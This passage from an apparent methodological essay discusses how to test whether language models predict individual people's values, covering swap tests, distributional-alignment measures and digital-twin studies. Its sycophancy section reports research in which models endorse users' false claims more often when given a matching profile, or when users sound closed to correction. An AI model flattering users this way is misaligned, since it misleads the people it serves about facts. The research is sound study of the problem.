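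Lee and colleagues also measured something close to how strongly a model's default affects its answers. They first asked about the dilemmas with no character description, which gave each model's own preference between two values, such as safety and self-esteem. Then they added a character who put one value first and calculated how far the answers moved towards that value, as a share of how far they could have moved. The stronger a model's own preference, the less its answers tended to move towards the opposing value. The correlation was weak over all the models tested (−0.24), stronger for Qwen (−0.63) and Llama (−0.55), and not significant for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. A tester should therefore include some pairs of people in which one person's values oppose the model's own preference, because that is where the model is most likely to substitute its own values for the person's.

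### Predicting a person or pleasing a user

If Ana asks a model about her own future views, an answer that suits her could come from her values or from *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy depends on the user's identity. They wrote 3,298 messages, or probes, designed to elicit agreement from a model. Each probe targets one of 953 synthetic personas and contains a claim that is false, contested or impossible to verify. An automated grader flagged answers in which the model should have challenged the claim but endorsed it or let it pass.

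The experiment covered 14 models under 13 conditions. In the simplest comparison, the model received a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the probe. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 22 per cent. A profile of the persona the probe was written for raised it by 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of a very different persona raised it by 0.35 points, which was not significant. The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

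The other ten conditions put a conversation of about 32,000 tokens before the probe, with or without the matched profile.

| Earlier conversation | Change without a profile (points) | Further change from adding the matched profile (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding only | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The matched persona's | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different persona's | +2.2 | +2.8 |
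| About half the matched persona's | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| About a tenth the matched persona's | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The short profile raised agreement only when it fit the probe. A different persona's chat, however, raised agreement slightly more than the matched persona's own chat did. Social conversation of any kind seems to make models more agreeable, so a tester who uses chat logs as dossiers should expect agreement to rise even with the wrong person's logs.

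The 6.6-point gap between matched and mismatched profiles could mean that models adapt their flattery to the person's opinions, or only that they respond to whether the profile covers the relevant subjects. Each probe was written for the matched persona, so the mismatched profile was also about the wrong subjects. A random swap in the news experiment has the same weakness. A profile of someone with similar interests but different opinions would separate the effect of opinions from the effect of subject matter.

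There is also some evidence that models don't use a profile to work out what its owner would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models rate how strongly each persona's description suggested that the persona wanted agreement. When the prompt included the matched profile, the models agreed no more with personas who wanted agreement than with those who welcomed correction, after adjustment for other features of the probes. This was a later, observational analysis, so it isn't conclusive. The wording of the message mattered far more. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34 per cent of the time when the user sounded closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user sounded open to it.

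None of these personas is real, and the study scored how models answer a user, not how well they predict one. It matters for swap tests because a model can pass them by flattering the user. Suppose Ana tells a model that nine in ten doctors want the law changed, which is false, and asks whether this proves her right. The model agrees when given her profile and corrects her when given Ben's. If answers are scored against Ana's present view, the model does better with her profile than with Ben's, so the swap contrast is positive. But the model has only repeated what she already thinks, and she might change her mind if she learned the true figure. A factual-correction test would detect this problem.

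The tester can also vary who asks. In one run, a researcher shows the model each dossier and asks what "this person" would conclude. In the other, the same dossier describes the user, who asks "What would I conclude?" Suppose the model predicts support of 6 for Ana and 2 for Ben when the researcher asks, but 7 and 1 when Ana and Ben ask about themselves. The dossiers account for a gap of 4 points, and changing who asks adds another 2. Ana's and Ben's values are the same in both runs, so the extra 2 points can't come from extrapolating those values.

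### Real people are less consistent than characters

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that written characters are too consistent. Three students who didn't know the intended answers labelled the characters in *CLASH* and agreed almost perfectly (0.985 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). That makes the answer key reliable, but three readers of a real interview would be very unlikely to agree so closely. When a character is built around one value, every sentence points to that value, so a model can reach the right answer from any of them.

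Political scientists have known since Philip Converse's work in the 1960s that most people's opinions on different issues are only loosely related. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared real answers to three American surveys with answers from models given each person's demographics, party and ideology. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated answers as in the real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The surveys measured people's present views. Reflection might make those views more consistent, but nobody has shown that it would make them as consistent as the simulated ones.

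A model with this habit will do well on written characters, especially those drafted by another model, because they are consistent in the way it expects. Real people hold odder combinations of views, and not just through carelessness. Bang and colleagues note that people mostly give the same answer when asked again, so Ben might still oppose assisted dying and favour stopping treatment on request next year, and a faithful model has to keep both views.

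Real dossiers also change what counts as a good result, because a model can overstate how much values predict people's answers. Among the survey participants whom Suchecki and Florès simulated, values accounted for about a third of what the recorded attributes could predict. That share rose to more than half in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and about 70 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the models' answers. When the researchers withheld the leading attribute, the second one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions.

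This seems to contradict the Deep Value Benchmark, in which models neglected values. The results probably differ because the survey profiles stated the values, while the benchmark's models had to infer them from choices. So a model may underuse Ana's values when they are implicit in her letters, and overuse them when a summary lists "autonomy" as her core principle. In the four-profile test, an answer that moved by 5 points when the reasons changed and not at all when the label changed could be as unfaithful as the stereotyped one.

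Real people's labels and reasons usually go together, a problem that written profiles solved. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) warns that predictions based on demographic profiles can match a group's average and still be wrong about every individual in it. A tester needs religious people who argue from autonomy and secular people who argue from sanctity, and a random sample may contain few of either. It makes sense to interview a large group, have readers who can't see the labels classify the reasons, and recruit extra people for the two rare combinations.

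If there are still too few, the tester can take Ben's real interview, with all its inconsistencies, and change only the sentence that gives his religion. The edited interview has no reference answer because it doesn't describe a real person, but the tester can still measure how much the change shifts the model's prediction and compare that shift with the difference religion makes among real people who give similar reasons.

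## Does the spread of answers match the human spread?

Person swaps and contrasting pairs test a model on particular people. A tester with a few hundred dossiers can also check whether the model's answers vary as much across the whole group as the people's answers do. *Distributional alignment* is researchers' term for how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread in a human group. They can measure it without knowing who gave which answer, so they can use published surveys. Those surveys record people's present views, as does all the evidence below.

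### Four measures

Suppose 100 people rate their support for a bill from 1 to 5, and 30 choose 1, 10 choose 2, 20 choose 3, 10 choose 4 and 30 choose 5. A model answering for the same 100 people chooses 2 for 20 of them, 3 for 60 and 4 for 20.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences between the shares. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose option *k*, and *q*ₖ is the model's share,

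*TV* = ½ × Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|.

The differences here are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so *TV* is 0.6. This means 60 per cent of the model's answers would have to change to match the people's.

Total variation ignores the order of the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that everyone answers with "A great deal". Total variation is 1 both for a model that always answers "A fair amount", which is nearly right, and for a model that always answers "Not at all", which is as wrong as it can be.

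The *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance, takes order into account. It treats the answers as heaps of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. With numbered options, this equals the sum of the gaps between running totals:

*W* = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|,

where *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of answers at option *k* or below. The running totals are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for the people and 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 for the model (both then reach 1). The gaps add up to 1.0, so the answers must move by one point on average.

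Santurkar and colleagues convert this distance into an *alignment score* between 0 and 1. For a question with *N* options, the score is

*A* = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

averaged over all the questions. In the example it is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. They leave out refusals, which have no place in the order.

The fourth measure is the *ratio of standard deviations*, the model's divided by the people's. Here it is 0.63 / 1.61, or 0.39. The table compares this model with three others on the same question.

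| Model's answers | Total variation | Earth mover's distance | Alignment score | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 twos, 60 threes, 20 fours | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 100 threes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20 of each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 50 ones, 50 fives | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Only the ratio in the last column shows whether a model has narrowed or exaggerated the disagreement. But it doesn't measure where the answers lie. If people answered 1, 2 and 3 and the model answered 3, 4 and 5, the ratio would be 1, a perfect match in spread. The ratio is calculated from the numbers attached to the options, so it depends on their order, but reversing the whole scale wouldn't change it.

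Alignment scores also tend to look high. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale can never score below 0.5, and in this example a model that spreads its answers evenly, whatever the question, scores 0.95. Baselines are therefore as necessary here as in a swap test.

### Early results, and how to ask for a distribution

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys. All 60 demographic groups they examined were closer to the overall population than any of the models was. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, as if everyone in those groups held it. A tester who checked only the most common answer would have judged the model highly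 representative of Democrats.

Telling a model which group to imitate helped a little, except with an early model called ada. Yet without such prompts, ada had the highest alignment score of the nine models for every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal. Both results could occur if ada spread its answers almost evenly whatever the prompt, though there may be other explanations.

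These scores came from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tried two alternatives, in which models either wrote out 30 answers in a row, as if sampling from the group, or stated the percentages directly. The results for GPT-4, averaged over three sets of questions, show how much the method matters.

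| How the researchers obtained GPT-4's distribution | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| A sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 |
| For comparison: equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

The same model did much better or much worse than equal shares, depending on the method. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because when Meister and colleagues described a biased coin in the prompt and gave its chance of landing heads, the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" were still far off. Some of the error in the sequences is unavoidable, since 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. A tester with only 30 dossiers should expect a similar error even from a perfect model.

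Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how demographic groups would answer. On the US opinion questions and a set about books, the guesses had a total variation of 0.250 from the groups' actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 when it stated percentages. Meister and colleagues don't consider outperforming the human guessers much of an achievement, since people are known to misjudge their political opponents' opinions, and nobody would base a survey on participants' guesses about one another.

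Stating percentages also doesn't require the model to represent any individual. GPT-4 might correctly state that 30 per cent of a group firmly oppose a bill and still fail to produce 30 firm opponents when it answers for 100 members one at a time. A test of extrapolated judgments has to use one dossier at a time, so the stated percentages are likely to overstate how well the model would match the human spread on such a test.

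### Newer models and harder questions

Results for newer models also depend on the method. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 727 Americans rated the morality of actions in 144 short scenarios. Asking a model for the same rating 500 times and pooling the replies was consistently among the worst ways to estimate the human spread. Asking for the share of people who would choose each rating, or for the mean and standard deviation, generally worked better. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviations correlated 0.53 with those of the human ratings, so they partly predicted which scenarios divide people.

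High scores on country surveys need careful interpretation. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the percentages eight models stated for 144 World Values Survey questions with answers from 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, at 0.862. On a five-option question, that score would mean answers are misplaced by about 0.55 points on average. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. It also scored 0.895 for Chile, but the average of human answers across countries matched Chile's answers even better.

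Liu and colleagues also found that prompting GPT-4 in Chinese instead of English, without telling it to answer as anyone in particular, raised its score for China from 0.815 to 0.853. A tester whose dossiers are in several languages should therefore translate them into one, since the model's answers might otherwise differ because of the languages rather than what people said.

Surveys mix divisive questions with ones on which most people agree, and an average can hide the difference. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) separates them. It uses 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had posted 51,776 verdicts with reasons. For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues collected as many verdicts from the models as from people, then compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable.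 (With only two options, this difference equals both the total variation and the earth mover's distance.)

The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average, and pooled verdicts from several models differed by 22. All did well when people nearly agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models, and even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time. A model that always gives the same verdict on an evenly split dilemma has a gap of 50 points. Tests of extrapolated values are probably most needed for dilemmas that divide people, so a good average over many easy questions is not very reassuring.

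The models' reasons were also less varied. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of the values the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs. Russo and colleagues then gave the models value profiles to reason from, drawn at random and weighted by how often people mention each value when discussing that topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on divided dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the average gap fell from 24 to 11.

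Since the gap on divided dilemmas ended up below the average of 8 points, it must have been above 8 on some of the others. That could happen if the profiles add variety even where people agree. The method came much closer to the human spread even though the profiles didn't describe any of the people whose verdicts the models were meant to match.

Dossiers about real people don't necessarily do better. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) had a model write descriptions of people from their film reviews, shopping records or survey answers, then used 30 descriptions at a time to simulate a demographic group. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, total variation was 0.169 with descriptions based on film reviews and 0.163 with those based on shopping. A single demographic fact, such as "You are male", did better, at 0.151. When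 descriptions were based on answers to 80 per cent of the survey's own questions and tested on the rest, they did better than a single fact in all three random splits (for example, 0.111 against 0.131). So richer material helped when it was close to the subject of the questions. The study scored only groups, and Lee and colleagues say they don't aim to reproduce individuals.

One of their other surveys shows why the choice of measure matters. The shopping descriptions did slightly better than no information about anyone on total variation (0.309 against 0.311) but clearly worse on earth mover's distance (0.532 against 0.474). With the descriptions, about as many answers were in the wrong place, but those answers were further on average from where they should have been.

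### A perfect score with the wrong people

Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model simulating them answers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Reversed model | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Model that always answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

The reversed model gives each answer exactly once, as the people do, so total variation and earth mover's distance are both 0, and the alignment score and the ratio of standard deviations are both 1. A tester who looked only at the spread would prefer this model to one that gives everyone a 3, even though the reversed model gives the strongest opponent the strongest supporter's answer and has twice the average error.

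All 120 ways of assigning those five answers to the five people have the same perfect distributional score. A swap test detects differences in who gets which answer, which these measures don't capture. The swap contrast for the reversed model is −1.0.

A bad distributional score is more informative than a good one. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average error possible under any matching of the model's answers to people, so the real average error can't be lower. A distance of 1.2 means the model is wrong about individuals by at least 1.2 points on average, while a distance of 0 is compatible with any average error from 0 to 2.4 in this example.

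Dillion and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer questions about family values as each of 16,000 survey participants, based on seven facts about that person, such as age, country and religion. The pooled answers matched the human spread within countries better than answers generated by asking the same question repeatedly. But the model's answers correlated only 0.28 with those of the participants it was simulating, and part of that correlation could come from predicting which statements most people accept. Dillion and colleagues warn against treating a good estimate of a group's variation as an accurate prediction of its members' judgments.

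Lee and colleagues ask each of their 30 simulated people for percentages for all the options, then average them. This raises a related problem, because if all 30 gave the whole group's percentages, the average would match the group perfectly even though the descriptions had made no difference. A tester who collects percentages can check for this by separating the variance within each simulated person's percentages from the variance between the simulated people's mean answers, much as repeated runs separate noise from differences between dossiers.

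For the bill at the start of this section, the variance of the people's answers is 2.6. If a model gave the group's percentages for each of the thirty people, the total variance would also be 2.6, but all of it would be within persons and none between them. A model that tells people apart must show some variance between persons, although adding random noise could also produce it.

### Today's spread is not the target

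Even a perfect match with today's spread might be wrong for extrapolated judgments, because reflection can change how much people disagree. Some of today's disagreement is plain confusion. Dillion and colleagues re-examined scenarios that an earlier research team had reworded, including one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals, and the standard deviation of their moral ratings was higher, at 1.66 compared with 1.30. Across all the scenarios in the analysis, more confusing ones tended to produce more varied ratings. If the same people had a chance to ask what the sentence meant, some of that variation would presumably disappear, and a faithful model should remove it too. (The study didn't test this.)

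Reflection can also widen disagreement. Most people asked about an obscure clause in an assisted dying bill might choose the middle option because they have never thought about it. After studying it for a year, some would support it and others would oppose it. A model whose extrapolated answers still clustered in the middle would match the original survey but be wrong about nearly everyone who had made up their mind.

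The spread can even stay the same when someone changes sides. When Carla learned what the bill really covered, her score rose from 2 to 7, while Ana's stayed at 8 and Ben's at 1. The standard deviation was about 3.8 both before and after. A tester who looked only at the spread would conclude that the correction had no effect.

There is also a moral reason not to aim for today's spread of answers. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model that perfectly represented human opinion might also reproduce human biases, and they offer their measures as a way to understand models, not as a score to maximize. Someone whose view rests on contempt for disabled people might give it up on reflection, and a model that kept the view in its extrapolation to preserve diversity would then misrepresent that person.

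### Why narrowing still needs an explanation

Today's spread is still a useful comparison, because models often show less disagreement than people do even when they aren't asked to imagine reflection, as with the Reddit verdicts. If a model's extrapolated judgments also vary less than people's answers do today, that tendency may be the cause, rather than agreement that people would reach by reflecting.

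Asking for both present and reflective views helps to separate the causes. Let *h* be the standard deviation of people's present answers, *m*₀ that of the model's predictions of those answers, and *m*₁ that of its extrapolated judgments. Then

*m*₁ / *h* = (*m*₀ / *h*) × (*m*₁ / *m*₀).

With invented values of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.5, this is 0.31 = 0.75 × 0.42. Only the second factor, 0.42, could be an effect of reflection, because the first comes from the model's predictions of what people think now. The second factor is therefore the one that needs an explanation.

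A good explanation of the narrowing would identify whose answers moved and why. If the narrowing comes from people like Carla, a factual-correction test can confirm that. If the model moves Ana, Ben and Carla towards the middle by similar amounts and gives a different reason for each, the narrowing remains unexplained.

The tester can also ask about tastes, such as what music people would want at their bedsides. Even Smith's strong form of convergence doesn't require people to share tastes, so if the answers about music narrow as much as the answers about the law, the model probably has a general tendency to make people alike. The tester can also compare results across many questions. Except on a very strong theory of convergence, reflection should sometimes increase disagreement. If the model's answers never grow further apart on any question, they are more likely to reflect a general tendency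 than the contents of the dossiers.

Caution is a more innocent cause of a narrow spread. A model with little information about Ana does well to predict an answer near the average for her, as Cronbach's analysis showed. The tester can check for this by asking for percentages instead of a single answer. If the percentages are spread widely around the middle, the model is uncertain where Ana would end up. If it puts 95 per cent on the middle option, it is predicting that she would become a moderate, and evidence in her dossier should support that.

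Asking for an explanation of a narrow result doesn't assume that the result is wrong. Rejecting every narrow result would assume that Ana and Ben must still differ after reflection, and someone who expects careful people to agree could reasonably object to that. The two possible mistakes also affect different people. A model that wrongly preserves disagreement leaves people with views they might have given up. If it wrongly removes disagreement, the people at the ends of the scale lose most, because the model reports that they would have abandoned their convictions, and anyone who sees only the answers will take the result for consensus.

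## Comparing simulated individuals with the people they represent

A model can match the spread of a group's answers while giving each person somebody else's answer. Researchers therefore have to compare each simulated answer with the answer of the person it represents. Two large projects have done this with long dossiers on each person, and their results differ on how much a dossier helps. Both asked about people's present views, so they test whether a model can describe a person as they are now. A model presumably has to manage this before anyone trusts its account of that person after a year of reflection.

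### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues returned to a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Over half of those questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered cognitive ability, economic preferences, common reasoning errors, shopping choices and 14 demographic facts. In 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in at least one of 19 new studies. The researchers had preregistered 164 outcomes for these studies, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a certain job. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then answered the same study questions as each participant, with that participant's earlier answers in its prompt.

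Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and the real answer, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. An error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives an accuracy of 0.833. The correlations are calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged over outcomes.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
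| Full dossier | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full dossier gave no significant gain in accuracy over demographics, but it did help the model rank people. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes but weak, at 0.197. An earlier test of simulations built from the same panel reported 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, but it had no demographic baseline, so it doesn't show how much of that accuracy demographics alone would have given.

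Peng and colleagues also measured how far the dossiers moved the model from its default, meaning the answers it gave with no dossier. Its answers with full dossiers were 0.175 of the scale away from the default and 0.252 away from the real person's answers. The simulated people were closer to the default than to the people they represented, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the default still has too much influence on the answers.

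That conclusion needs some care, because by Cronbach's algebra a good forecaster with weak evidence should stay near the average too. Suppose the best possible predictions from a set of dossiers correlate *r* with people's answers, and the model default equals the average human answer. The typical distances (root mean squares, in units of the human standard deviation) are then

*r* from the default, and √(1 − *r*²) from the person.

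The forecast is closer to the default than to the person whenever *r* is below about 0.71. At *r* = 0.2 the distances are 0.2 and 0.98, so a forecaster who used the evidence perfectly would stay about five times closer to the default than to the person. GPT-4.1 moved much further from its default. Without a dossier, its answers were 0.266 of the scale away from people's. The full dossier shifted them by 0.175 but brought them only 0.014 closer to the right person. Some of the shift was random variation between runs, and the real default isn't exactly the human average. Even so, the dossiers seem to have changed the answers a good deal, but mostly not towards the person, which in a swap test would make the model sensitive but not very correct.

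Demographics explain part of the movement. The answers from full dossiers were 0.132 away from those based on demographics alone, closer than they were to the default or to the person. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, meaning that the model relies heavily on age, income and party even when it has hundreds of the person's own answers. A cautious forecaster would also stay near the group's typical answer, but it would gain some accuracy from the person's other answers, and GPT-4.1 gained almost none.

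The simulated people also differed too little from one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the real answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140. One possible repair is to stretch the simulated answers until their spread matches that of the real ones. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried a similar repair on simulated answers to a personality questionnaire, adjusting them to follow the human distribution. In every model they tested, this lowered the correlations with the real people's answers to each item.

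Simulations in Peng and colleagues' study were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A model whose answers lean towards the middle will be most accurate for people with moderate views. Simulations of Ana and Ben, who hold firm views on opposite sides, are likely to be less accurate than the average suggests.

### Two hours of conversation

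*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the more encouraging evidence. Its autumn 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. In 2024, 1,052 American adults talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their lives and their opinions on current issues. They also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which shows how well people's first responses predict their later ones.

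Park and colleagues counted how often the simulation picked the same option as the person across 150 survey questions. For the games, they measured the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched (%) | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or the average in the games | 59.3 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.27 |
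| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.21 |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone matches 59.3 per cent of people's answers, and people give the same answer when asked again 79.5 per cent of the time, so knowledge of individuals could add about 20 percentage points. Demographics added one point, while the interview and survey together added 13.5, or about two-thirds of the possible gain.

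Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with the default answer, the one the model gave for nobody in particular, on 200 of the participants. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the default answer 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on both interview and survey answers reversed this, agreeing with the default 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. Random variation in the model's answers couldn't produce that reversal, because it would lower both figures. A similar test for stereotyping compared the simulations with predictions from age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on the short self-written paragraph agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 points. Those based on the interview and survey agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points.

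The spread of the simulated survey answers also improved, with their standard deviation rising from 0.70 of the human value with demographics to 0.87 with the full material. Simulated opinions followed political ideology less closely, though still more closely than real ones. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. A newer model doesn't necessarily reproduce the spread better. GPT-4o, which Park and colleagues had used earlier, narrowed the spread only slightly when it had only demographics, but it was less accurate than Opus.

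In the games, by contrast, no simulation predicted people's choices better than the average choice did, and simulations based on the rich dossiers were, if anything, slightly worse than those based on demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is involved.

Several of the researchers founded or partly own companies that sell simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed. They preregistered the interview comparison, but not the combined condition or the tests for distortion. They keep the interviews private, so outsiders can't check how close the interviews come to the survey questions.

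### Why the two studies disagree

The evidence is poor for the obvious explanation, that Opus 5.5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro and found that none did better overall than GPT-4.1. In Park and colleagues' study, the interview and survey improved the stronger model's score by about as much as the weaker one's. GPT-4o rose from 56.2 to 68.3 per cent and Opus from 60.4 to 72.8, a gain of about 12 points each.

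More importantly, the studies differ in how closely the predicted answers relate to the data used to predict them. Park and colleagues predicted people's answers to a survey from their other answers to that survey and from an interview on overlapping subjects. They removed 27 questions that nearly repeated an interview question. The interview still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Some of these questions concern facts about a person's life more than values. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues used personality scores and reasoning tests to predict reactions to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, which requires a much larger inference.

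Both studies also trained conventional statistical models on other participants' answers to the questions being predicted. In Peng and colleagues' study, such a model never reached a correlation of 0.29, even after training on 650 people. In Park and colleagues' study, one matched 72.6 per cent of the survey answers, almost exactly what Opus achieved with no such training. Peng and colleagues' dossiers therefore seem to have contained little information about the outcomes for any method to use, while Park and colleagues' contained a lot. Zhang and Ma found something similar for personality, where a small set of relevant items predicted people's questionnaire answers nearly as well as everything the researchers knew about them.

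Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Predicting common answers can raise a simulation's score on Park and colleagues' main measure, but not on Peng and colleagues' correlations. Park and colleagues' personality results show how large this effect can be. Simulations based on demographics correlated 0.73 with people's scores across the five traits, yet their error was 0.65, the same as for a method that gave everyone the average score. The high correlation reflects normative accuracy, since most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. Zhang and Ma analysed simulations built from the same panel as Peng and colleagues' and found both weak and strong correlations in one set of answers. Correlations across people for a single item were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce, while correlations across the items for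 one person were medium to large.

Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though. On survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers. Their method estimates how strongly the attitudes behind the answers are related, which gives higher values than correlating the answers themselves, but 0.64 is still far above 0.197.

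A question about what Ana would conclude after a year of study is probably further from anything in her dossier than the questions in either study were from the material used to answer them. If so, Peng and colleagues' results are the better guide for a tester. Ana's statements about closely related moral questions are most likely to help, and a broad personality profile is a poor substitute for them, however long it is.

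### How a generic answer wins

Earlier work on values had faced the same difficulty. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the World Values Survey into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 statements the person had chosen and asked which of several new statements the person would choose. The new statements again expressed present views. In the simpler version of the test, the options differed only in which side of a question they took, while in the finer version they also differed in degree, such as "very" or "quite".

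| Prediction | Two-sided options (% right) | Finer options (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Answer of the most similar other person | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| Small model trained on other respondents | 73.3 | 59.9 |

None of the ten models tested, all now old, beat the most common answer, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close on the two-sided options, with 64.7. The last two rows show that the statements contained information about the individual that GPT-4o failed to extract. The first and fourth rows differ by 10 points, so the model default can be some way from what most people think. A method that used the actual most common answer would be much harder to beat.

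Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question and 20 answer no. One model predicts yes for everyone. Another reads each person's dossier and predicts correctly 75% of the time, both for people who said yes and for people who said no.

| | Right about the 80 | Right about the 20 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reads the dossiers | 60 | 15 | 75 |

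The model that ignores the dossiers is more accurate overall, although it is wrong about every person in the minority. The second model would have to be right about individuals more than 80 per cent of the time to beat it, and Park and colleagues' participants matched their own earlier answers no more than 80 per cent of the time when asked the same questions again. Researchers who choose between systems by accuracy alone may therefore end up with substitution.

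A model's generic answer can predict a person's choice even better than another person's answer does. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed a broad sample of Americans pairs of short life stories that differed in income, length of life, work, family and many other ways, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without any information about the respondents. Two people's choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.22, while GPT-5.4's choice and a person's had a correlation of 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned before answering.

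This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 modelled any individual well. In the example above, the majority answer matches a person's choice in 80 per cent of cases, while a second person picked at random matches it in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent, because the second person may belong to the minority. People are also inconsistent. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two choices had a correlation of only 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues model this by assuming that people answer at random a share *e* of the time. The retest correlation is then (1 − *e*)², which makes *e* about 0.30. After accounting for this noise, they estimate that an average of 20 per cent of people prefer the life that the majority rejects.

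These estimates put a limit on what a generic answer can achieve. If a predictor always knew the majority's preference and never varied, its correlation with a person's choice would be about

0.70 × (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.42.

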